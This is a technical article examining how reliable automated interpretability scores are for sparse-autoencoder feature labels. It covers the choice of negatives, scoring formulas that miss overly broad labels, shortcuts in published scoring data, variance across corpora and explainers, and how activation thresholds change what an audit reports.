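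In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a larger gap on 49 GPT-2 features. Given the same labels and passages, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached a mean simulation score of 0.331, while Llama 8B reached 0.194. Both scorers were using the labels, since their scores fell to 0.013 and 0.019 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. A low score can therefore mean either that the label is poor or that the scorer made poor use of a good one.

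### Which passages serve as negatives

Suppose that an auditor tests "legal text" as a label for the "shall" feature by detection, with 50 positives and 50 negatives. The scorer accepts 48 of the positives. If the negatives are random web passages, it might wrongly accept only one of them, perhaps a news story about a court case. The balanced accuracy is then

½ (48/50 + 49/50) = 0.97

Now the auditor replaces the random negatives with 50 passages of legal text that do not activate the feature, such as judgments, statutes and contracts without the word "shall". The scorer follows the label and accepts 45 of them:

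½ (48/50 + 5/50) = 0.53

The label's score drops from an excellent 0.97 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though the feature, label, scorer and formula are all the same. If a share h of the negatives is legal text, the expected score is 0.97 − 0.44h, so an auditor could report almost any value from 0.53 to 0.97 by choosing the mixture of negatives.

Both extremes are correct, but they measure different things. The score of 0.97 means the label separates the feature's passages from ordinary web text, which may be enough for an auditor who wants a rough map of a dictionary. The score of 0.53 means the label does not separate them from other legal text. The second comparison is usually the important one in a safety audit. A feature labeled "deception" has to be distinguished from features for fiction, accusations and poker, and random web passages rarely involve these topics.

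Random negatives are still the usual choice, though Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random negative seldom contains even the feature's typical word. Testing a label on such negatives therefore can't distinguish a feature that responds to "shall" everywhere from one that responds to it only in contracts. They suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, which are likely to respond to related text. They also cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

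In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) score labels using negatives that are similar to the positives but do not activate the feature. They report that these close negatives are better at exposing faulty labels, and that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. The invented example suggests that this tendency could persist because a team that tunes its prompt to raise the score has little reason to make its labels narrower if random negatives almost never lower the scores of broad ones.

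An auditor who uses close negatives has to decide how close they should be. Almost any short label would fail to distinguish a positive from a negative that differs by one word. A score against close negatives is therefore informative only if the auditor also reports how she found them.

### Formulas that overlook broad labels

Even with a representative set of negatives, some formulas barely lower the score when a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show this with two sanity checks. Both start from a correct description of a neuron, given as a list of the inputs it covers. The missing labels test removes a random half of the list, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many wrong inputs as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases.

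When a feature is rarely active, balanced accuracy can be close to 1 even if the label is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and its label fits those 100 plus 100 others. Half of the passages that fit the label do not activate the feature. But the label still correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 passages where the feature is inactive, so its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + 0.999), or 0.9995. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ignores correctly rejected negatives, drops from 1 for a perfect label to 0.67 for this one. The Pearson correlation between the label and the activity, both coded as 0 or 1, drops from 1 to 0.71.

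Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real neurons and similar units in eight settings, covering image and language models. The table gives the share of units for which each score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Description too narrow | Description too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (checks active inputs only) | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
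| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

The team traces most of the failures to units that are rarely active. On units active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected overly broad descriptions. SAE training favors rarely active features, so this is a serious problem for the usual detection and fuzzing formulas. It also affects simulation, because a formula that otherwise passes will fail when used with the mixture of strongest and random passages that Bills and colleagues used.

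Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are either). Purity is closest to a reversed form of the precision-recall measure. The team calls that form borderline because it passed on real units but failed in theory when exactly half of the inputs were active. Scores that rely on newly generated text, such as clarity, have the opposite weakness and favor narrow labels. If a feature for pets is labeled "cats", the sentences a model writes about cats may all activate it, and the score won't show that the label leaves out dogs.

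In a second experiment, the team used units whose correct descriptions were known and checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, but its result fell to 0.66 with the mixture of strongest and random inputs. This supports the sanity checks, which set only a minimum standard.

But a better formula does not make up for a small sample. In the invented case, only about one negative in a thousand belongs to the group that the label wrongly covers. An auditor who draws 100 negatives at random has a 90% chance of getting none from that group, and then F1 and balanced accuracy are both perfect. She needs either thousands of negatives or a deliberate search for close ones.

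### A rule that ignores the label

A fuzzing score is supposed to measure how well a label describes a feature. Chen asked how well a rule could score on the same test without using the label or the text.

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for a dictionary of GPT-2 small, typically with 20 positives and 5 negatives per feature. Each positive is a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, the center. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the maximum in the window, so the marks almost always include the center. For negatives, it picks the marked positions at random but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the same positions recur. These positions almost never include the center.

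Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the center token is marked. On 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models used as scorers averaged 0.838. A second rule uses only the number of marks, which averages 3.6 in negative examples and 1.9 in positive ones, and it reached 0.969.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If that inference is wrong, only the positions of the marks on negatives would be affected. When Chen assumed that these positions were uniformly random, the center rule fell to 0.880 and was ahead on 523 of 1,001 scoring runs, which is not a significant majority (p = 0.16). The result for the counting rule is more robust because it does not depend on the positions.

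Other pipelines have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 use longer windows in which the peak can fall anywhere. The center rule drops to 0.552 on these runs, but the counting rule reaches 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. This comparison covers only 12 features. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' Delphi software always marks one particular position in negatives, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. Chen also found that, for every feature in the test, Delphi's explainer had already received 10 of the 50 passages later used for scoring, which could favor labels that fit those passages too closely.

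Simulation data can contain a shortcut as well. In OpenAI's 2023 release, the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly come first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five passages, and none elsewhere, scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have exploited it. But the result means a scorer can get a respectable simulation score by recognizing the right passages, even though simulation is supposed to test whether it can find the right tokens.

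Scorers may not use a shortcut even if the data contains one. Chen found only 16 items for each of three scorers where the center mark and the correct answer disagreed, and on those the scorers mostly gave the correct answer. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well, so Chen leaves open whether they use the number of marks. Tests by Paulo and colleagues offer some reassurance because randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on fuzzing, and wrong labels should have scored much higher if the scorer had relied mainly on the marks.

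Chen then tested whether the flawed windows change the ranking of features. Jev simulated 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's windows and once on windows cut at random positions from ordinary text. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the new windows were also longer and had a different mix of passages. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, and the test Chen had planned in advance did not show that the peak's position changes the ranking. This is weak evidence that the flawed windows preserve rankings, because it comes from only 49 features and one scorer. Even with a correlation of 0.732, the two rankings could have different features at the top, where auditors look.

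Chen's proposed remedy for fuzzing follows from a simple bound. For any rule that uses only the marks,

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed on positives and negatives. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Copying the marks of a random positive onto each negative of the same length would make TV zero, and no such rule could then beat 0.5. Chen derived this fix but did not build it. In the meantime, an auditor can report the best score of a rule that ignores the label beside the scorer's own, and repeat the test with shuffled labels.

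### High scores without a trained model

A label can also score well on a fair test and still reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They used Llama 70B to label and score 100 features from each SAE.

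For the largest model, the fuzzing AUC of the random copies overlapped with that of the trained model. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding that scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. A control gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so that "shall" had no consistent representation, and its scores were close to chance. The scoring method could therefore be used to distinguish structure from noise, but not to determine whether the structure came from training.

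The structure in a random network probably comes from the text itself. Each word enters the network as a fixed vector, and random weights scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. An SAE can then find a feature for a single word, and a label such as "the word 'shall'" will be accurate and its high score justified. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained model they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference, which matters to an auditor looking for abstract concepts.

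The experiment covers one family of models, and the team does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The team concludes more narrowly that a high average score does not show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, which agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Good reconstruction does not show this either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

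Low scores are just as hard to interpret. In an informal 2026 experiment, a forum user compared three labeling methods on 40 features from a dictionary of 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. One method used the five passages that activated each feature most strongly. The other two used a separate network's descriptions of Gemma's internal state on those passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them. Neither model was weak, but all three methods scored near chance on both detection and fuzzing.

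The positives in that test were the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation. One feature was labeled as being about selling on the website Redbubble, which was the subject of its top three passages. Its lower-ranked passages included a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit. The label may have been too narrow, or the feature may have had no pattern to describe, like most of those that Meng and colleagues inspected. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed to include some features with known correct labels and check whether those labels scored well.

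## How much of the score variation comes from each choice

Van der Ben and colleagues come closest to showing which choices affect a score most, because they measured five choices under one setup. They conclude that the passages behind a score matter most, the explainer much less, and the design of the SAE hardly at all. Their tables support the conclusions about passages and explainers better than the one about SAE design, and the results for random draws seem to include an effect other than chance.

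### What the team varied

In the basic setup, Gemini Flash, a small Google model, reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. The passages come from a sample of 10,000 from the Pile, a large, mixed text collection that was also the SAEs' training data. Gemini Flash then scores the label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The team changed one part of this setup at a time.

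| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten passages |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Phrasing | The original label and three paraphrases |
| SAE design | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, standard |

A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest feature values across a batch of tokens, a Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, and a standard SAE uses a penalty to keep values low. The team ran every experiment on Pythia 160M and on Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and trained its own SAEs for Apertus. Most experiments covered about 160 to 270 features.

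The draw experiment differs from the basic setup only in how passages are chosen. Taking the ten strongest passages from a fixed corpus always gives the same passages, so the team instead drew ten at random from each feature's 100 strongest. The results apply to pipelines that sample their passages, and less directly to pipelines that always take the strongest.

### How steady one feature's score is

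The team's main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance from lasting differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance in a single feature's score when the conditions change. An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps the same score under all conditions. The team calls values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

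For draws, the team estimated the ICC with the simplest of several formulas. If each feature has m scores, let B be m times the variance of the features' average scores, and let W be the average variance of one feature's m scores. Then

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on another. B is 0.18 and W is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.95. The table gives the team's results, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it.

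| Choice | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Phrasing | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every kind of score becomes unreliable by the team's standard when the passages change, whether the new ones come from another corpus or another draw. Rewording a label has little effect on the reliability of simulation and detection scores. This suggests that the scorer's own randomness is also small for those two methods, since it would affect the scores of reworded labels too. Gemini Flash both wrote and graded the paraphrases, which could make the scores look steadier than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia stayed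 at 0.80 or above for simulation and detection but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

An ICC can be low because each feature's score varies a lot or because the features hardly differ from one another. With a within-feature variance of 0.002, for example, the ICC is 0.83 if the variance between features is 0.01, but 0.33 if it is 0.001. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes the same effect in medical research, where a study can raise its ICC by recruiting people who differ more in age.

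The published ICC and standard deviations imply that a new draw typically changes a Pythia feature's detection score by about 0.05 and its simulation score by about 0.35. Both ICC values count as poor, but only the change in detection score is small enough for an auditor to tolerate.

It matters even more for fuzzing, which the team calls unreliable under every condition. The average fuzzing scores all lie between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing and far below Paulo and colleagues' scores. In this setup, the test seems to have barely distinguished good labels from bad ones, so there was little for the ICC to measure. The result gives more reason to distrust this version of fuzzing than fuzzing in general.

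### A shift that affected every feature

Feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE is the team's most striking example. The explainer wrote nearly the same label on all five draws, and the detection score was 0.650 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. On three of the draws the label was identical, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The label can't explain the differences among those three scores, and the team attributes them to the passages used for scoring.

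The averages over all features suggest a further cause.

| Draw | Feature 2208, simulation | Pythia average, simulation | Apertus average, simulation | Pythia average, purity | Apertus average, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

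The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, although the study describes average scores as stable across most conditions. If the draws were independent and random, lucky and unlucky passages would largely cancel out over 239 features, and the average would vary by only about 0.02. The two models' averages also rise and fall together and are almost equal on every draw, even though the models have different features.

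Something must have affected all the features at once. It may have been a shared random seed, which would make each draw take the same ranks from every feature's pool in the same order. A scorer that tends to give higher numbers to passages near the start of a list, for example, would then do well on some draws and badly on others, whatever the feature. Chen found a similar restarted seed in the software behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores. The published results aren't enough to tell whether the same thing happened here.

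Feature 2208's simulation score mostly shifts with the average for all features. It is within 0.1 of that average on four of the five draws, and only its 0.73 on the second draw stands out, so the feature is a weaker example of instability than it first appears.

The shift also distorts the ICC. If the three invented features had scored 0.3, 0.0 and −0.3 on the second draw, each would have lost 0.6 and their order would be unchanged. B would still be 0.18, but W would also be 0.18, and the ICC would drop to 0. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this formula is "invalid and misleading" when whole conditions shift. They show that it then estimates

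(σ²_f − σ²_c/m) / (σ²_f + σ²_c + σ²_v − σ²_c/m)

where σ²_f is the variance between features, σ²_c the variance of the shifts and σ²_v the remaining noise. A large enough σ²_c makes the result negative. That probably explains the negative values in the ICC table, which van der Ben and colleagues interpret as rankings less consistent than chance.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend also reporting a consistency ICC, σ²_f / (σ²_f + σ²_v), which ignores shifts. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the study, it is roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus for simulation, and 0.12 and 0.01 for purity. The shift made the draws look somewhat less reliable than they were, but the scores would still be very unreliable without it. Whatever caused the shift may also have added noise to individual scores, and only a rerun could rule that out.

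A simpler explanation for the noise is that each simulation score may be a correlation over only ten pairs of numbers. The study defines simulation in the usual way, but with the prompt it prints, the scorer gives one number per text instead of one per token, and each draw has ten passages. If the team used that prompt, random guessing alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33, about as much as they moved. All ten passages also come from the feature's 100 strongest, so there is little difference in strength for the scorer to predict. Predicting every token would give about 320 pairs instead of ten, though neighboring tokens aren't independent. The simulation results may therefore be weak evidence about the method that Bills and colleagues introduced.

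### What a different corpus changes

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences between them. A feature for medical text, for example, may have clear examples on Wikipedia and poor ones in computer code, so its score should differ. The team argues that this can't be the whole explanation because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. It cites a top-ten lift of 0.68 for this pair on both models. In its table of results, however, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and the Apertus average is 0.97. The argument is plausible, but the published numbers don't isolate the Pile and C4.

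The examples in the study show what a new corpus can do to a label.

| Feature | Label from the Pile | Label from another corpus | Simulation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3070 (Pythia) | Products, services or technical processes | Disclosures and directives (Wikipedia) | 0.81 and 0.44 |
| 7223 (Pythia) | Bacterial species, often in infections | Computer viruses (code) | 0.87 and 0.79 |
| 4081 (Apertus) | Titles and headings | Passive constructions with "by" (Wikipedia) | 0.68 and 0.64 |
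| 63699 (Apertus) | Headings and introductions | Assembly language (code) | 0.68 and 0.82 |

The two labels for feature 7223 could reflect one broad idea of infection. For feature 63699, it is hard to see what headings have in common with passive constructions or assembly language. The team cites this feature as a case of stability because its scores changed little. For an auditor, it is closer to a case of instability, because two people who used different corpora would get good scores for unrelated labels.

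These cases also weaken the team's finding that labels stay similar when scores change. The team measured similarity as the cosine between numerical representations of the labels. The average was 0.94 for paraphrases, 0.89 for draws on Pythia, and 0.84 and 0.82 for corpora on the two models. But feature 4081, whose labels have no obvious concept in common, averaged 0.81, so labels that average 0.82 can evidently have quite different meanings. The study gives no figure for randomly paired labels to compare these averages with. The identical labels of feature 2208 still prove that a score can change without the label, but they don't show that labels stay much the same when the corpus changes.

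### Whether the same features come out on top

An auditor with limited time may look only at the features with the best scores, so the team also compared top-k lists, the k features that score highest under each condition. For two lists A and B, the Jaccard index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If there are N features in total, two random lists of k features have a Jaccard index of about k / (2N − k). Top-k lift is the observed index divided by this chance value. For 250 features and lists of ten, the chance value is 10/490, or 0.020. If the two lists share one feature, they contain 19 different features between them, so the observed index is 1/19, or 0.053, and the lift is 2.6.

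| Features on both lists | Jaccard index | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 0.429 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 49.0 |

Lift makes small overlaps look large. The team treats a lift of 2 as the minimum for relying on a list, and one shared feature out of ten exceeds it. Two random lists of this size share at least one feature about 34% of the time, so a single pair could easily pass by luck. An average over many pairs is less likely to.

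The team credits this minimum to Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, a paper about choosing input variables for classifiers. Kuncheva doesn't use lift. Her index subtracts the overlap expected by chance and divides by the largest possible improvement on it:

I = (r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where r is the number of features on both lists. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for random ones. One common feature out of ten gives 0.06. Kuncheva speaks of high stability from 0.5, which would take six common features here.

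The next table gives the average lift for lists of ten, again with Pythia first.

| Choice | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Explainer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 3.8 |
| Phrasing | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 42.9 / 30.2 |

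For simulation, changing the corpus or the draw gives a list that overlaps with the original about as much as a random list would. Detection and purity lists overlap only slightly more than that under new draws. A shift that lowers every score equally can't explain the low overlap, because lift, unlike the ICC, depends only on the order of the scores. Detection lists from different corpora overlap much more than chance would predict, especially on Apertus, but even with a lift of 9, most of the list is different.

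Ties make the detection lists less informative. Each detection score is based on yes-or-no answers for ten positive and ten negative examples, so it can only be a multiple of 0.05. In the draw experiment, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, or one step. Many features must have had the same score, so the tie-breaking rule would have decided which of them made the top ten.

### Dividing up the variance

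To compare all five choices directly, the team modeled each score as an overall average plus separate random contributions:

score = μ + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + SAE design

The team estimated the variance of each contribution with restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for such models, and divided it by the total variance. The table shows the resulting percentages, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

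| Choice | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Phrasing | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Corpus and draw together account for 63% to 88% of the variance in simulation, detection and purity. The explainer accounts for 5% to 11%, and SAE design for 0% to 15%. The study's text gives some different numbers, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw's share of simulation variance on Pythia, and a maximum of 11% instead of 15% for SAE design. These differences don't change which choices account for most of the variance, but anyone citing an exact share should say where it comes from.

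The shares add up to about 100% without the contribution of the features themselves, although the study's formula for the total includes it. The shares therefore show only how the choices compare with one another. The ICC gives an auditor a better idea of how large the choices' combined effect is relative to real differences between features.

The team's central claim is that the four pipeline choices together produce more variance than SAE design. In seven of the eight columns of results, SAE design also has a smaller share than each pipeline choice on its own. The exception is detection on Apertus, where its share is larger than those of both the explainer and phrasing. These individual comparisons are stronger evidence than the combined total, because five equal contributions would still give 80% for the pipeline choices against 20% for SAE design.

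A more serious problem is that the shares don't measure the same thing. On Pythia, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the corpora and from 0.60 to 0.76 across the SAE designs. The two choices moved the average by about the same amount, yet the corpus has a 38% share and SAE design has 2%. The corpus share apparently includes changes in individual features' scores, which largely cancel out in an average. The SAE design share includes only the difference between averages, because SAEs of different designs have different features and a feature can't be tracked from one design to another.

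The study gives convincing evidence that corpus and draw change the scores of individual features. Its evidence that they matter far more than SAE design is weaker, because researchers usually compare designs by their average scores. On Pythia, the draw affected average simulation scores far more than SAE design did, the corpus affected them about as much as SAE design, and the explainer and phrasing affected them much less.

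The team also compared the designs by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. On Pythia, the largest absolute value was 0.44, for the difference in simulation scores between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs. The team describes all the differences on Apertus as small, but the reported detection figures (averages of 0.700 for BatchTopK and 0.619 for Matryoshka) give a d of about 0.7 if the groups are of equal size.

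But that difference may not come from the designs. The team scored the BatchTopK SAE for Apertus in several experiments with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The average detection score was 0.69 or 0.70 in three of them and 0.62 in the explainer experiment. The average simulation score was between 0.49 and 0.53 in the same three and 0.67 in the explainer experiment. Each experiment used a different random sample of features, but with about 250 features, the sampling should make little difference. Some unreported difference between the runs had about as much effect as replacing the SAE, which gives some support to the team's warning about comparing scores from different papers.

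The Apertus SAEs differ in training length as well as design, and the Matryoshka dictionary is smaller. The standard SAE activates roughly 4,000 features on each token, about 6% of its total, while BatchTopK activates 160. This makes the standard SAE much harder to use, but its average simulation score was 0.64, compared with 0.51 for BatchTopK.

The number of options for each choice also limits how well its variance can be estimated. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, discusses a guideline from ecology that estimating this kind of variance takes at least five groups (here, options). *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* adds that with fewer, the estimate may come out as zero. Gomes points out that the evidence for the exact number is thin, but the reasoning is sound, since it is hard to estimate the spread of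 a group from a few values. Only the draws meet the guideline, because the study had four corpora, three SAE designs and two explainers. Its interval of 4% to 7% for the explainer's share of simulation variance on Pythia therefore can't cover the uncertainty about explainers that weren't tested.

The team acknowledges that it used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so none of the variation in its scores comes from the choice of scorer. Chen's comparison of two scorers suggests that this choice could have mattered more than the choice of explainer.

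### A small share that still changes the list

The choice of explainer accounts for a small share of the score variation, which is consistent with the earlier finding that capable explainers get similar average scores. On Pythia, Gemini Flash's labels averaged 0.740 for simulation and 0.643 for detection, while GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.753 and 0.637. Because GPT-4o-mini tends to write longer labels, the team also tested both models with a ten-word limit. The limit lowered both explainers' simulation and detection scores on Apertus but made little difference on Pythia.

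However, the features with the best scores often differed. There is only one pair of explainers, so each lift value converts directly to a number of shared features.

| Scoring method | In both top tens, Pythia | In both top tens, Apertus | In both top twenties, Pythia | In both top twenties, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Detection | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Fuzzing | 3 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
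| Purity | 6 | 2 | 13 | 7 |

Detection scores on Pythia have an ICC of 0.75, but the two explainers' top-ten lists share only one feature. This can happen because the ICC reflects all the features, including those with clearly poor labels, while the top ten depends on small differences and ties among the highest-scoring features. The confidence intervals for lift are wide, and another pair of explainers could agree more or less than this one.

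An auditor who reports only the average score of a dictionary's labels would get nearly the same number from either explainer. If she instead inspected the ten highest-scoring features, switching explainers would replace four to nine of them.

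## How activation thresholds change what a feature appears to detect

A feature's value on a token is a number, but most statements in an audit are yes-or-no claims about whether a feature was active in a transcript. Converting the number to a yes or no requires a threshold. A typical audit involves four thresholds, and "active" can refer to any of them.

| Threshold | What it decides | Who usually sets it |
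|---|---|---|
| The SAE's own | Whether the feature has a value above zero on a token | The SAE's developer, through design and training |
| Marking | Which tokens the explainer or scorer sees marked as active | The author of the labeling software |
| Evaluation | Whether a feature is active enough to get a label and a score | The researcher who labels the dictionary |
| Reporting | Whether the feature counts as present in an audited text | The auditor |

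An auditor who downloads a labeled dictionary chooses only the reporting threshold. The other three come with the download, often without documentation.

### What counts as active inside the SAE

Researchers usually call a feature active on a token if its value is above zero. Even this rule relies on a threshold, because the SAE's function σ has already zeroed most of the encoder's raw values. The SAE's design determines whether σ keeps a raw value of 3 or zeroes it.

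| SAE design | When a raw value of 3 survives |
|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | Always, because it is positive |
| JumpReLU | If the threshold learned for this feature is below 3 |
| TopK | If it is among the k largest raw values on this token |
| BatchTopK | If it is among the n × k largest raw values in a batch of n tokens |

A JumpReLU feature with a learned threshold of 2 never has a value between 0 and 2, so an auditor who lowers her reporting threshold from 2 to 0.5 will see no change. She might wrongly conclude that her finding is robust. In a TopK SAE, a feature with the same raw value on two tokens can be active on the first and inactive on the second, because more of the other features have higher values on the second.

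In a BatchTopK SAE, whether a feature is active on a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced this design so that an SAE could use more features on complicated tokens and fewer on simple ones. One SAE in the paper used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, so the SAE keeps the four largest raw values. The first token, "exam", has raw values of 5.0, 1.5 and 0.4, and the auditor is interested in the feature whose value is 1.5.

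| Raw values on the other token | Values the SAE keeps | The auditor's feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 | 5.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | Active |
| 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 | 6.0, 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 | Inactive |

Both rows show the same feature on the word "exam", but the feature is active in only one. Two auditors who use the same BatchTopK dictionary can therefore get different values for the same transcript if they both apply the batch rule but group their texts into different batches.

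To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule after training with a single fixed threshold:

θ = average over many batches of the smallest positive value that survives

In the example, the smallest surviving values are 0.9 and 3.0, so θ is 1.95 and the auditor's feature is inactive in both batches. Whether a feature is active no longer depends on the batch, but every feature now has the same threshold. A feature whose raw values rarely exceed 1.95 will almost never be active, even if it was often active under the batch rule.

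*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives each feature its own threshold instead. The procedure runs the SAE on 5 million tokens and records how often each feature is active under the batch rule. It then sets each feature's threshold so that the feature's raw value exceeds it about as often. If a feature was active on 500 of the 5 million tokens, its raw value should exceed the new threshold on about 500 tokens. These may not be the same tokens, and a different calibration corpus could give a different threshold.

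The chosen sparsity also changes the SAE's own threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found much higher thresholds in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. When more features could be active per token, the BatchTopK threshold fell, while the JumpReLU thresholds rose and varied more from feature to feature. An activation above zero is therefore not a common standard for comparing features from different SAEs.

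### One feature at two reporting thresholds

Suppose an auditor has 20 transcripts of 500 tokens each. Four of them contain deception, on 25 tokens each, so the concept is present on 100 of the 10,000 tokens. She tries two activation thresholds for a feature that seems related to deception. Precision is the share of active tokens on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature is active.

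| | Above zero | Above half the feature's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 200 | 30 |
| Active tokens with deception | 80 | 28 |
| Precision | 80/200 = 40% | 28/30 = 93% |
| Recall | 80/100 = 80% | 28/100 = 28% |
| Label from these tokens | "secrets, bluffs and withheld information" | "explicit lies" |
| Transcripts with an active token | 20 | 6 |
| Audit statement | "A feature for withheld information was active in all 20 transcripts." | "A feature for explicit lies was active in 6 of 20 transcripts." |

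Both statements are accurate, but a reader would infer from the first that the problem is widespread and from the second that it is occasional. The counts of 20 and 6 are based on the assumption that the 120 wrong tokens above zero are spread over all the transcripts, and that the two wrong tokens above half the maximum are in two honest transcripts.

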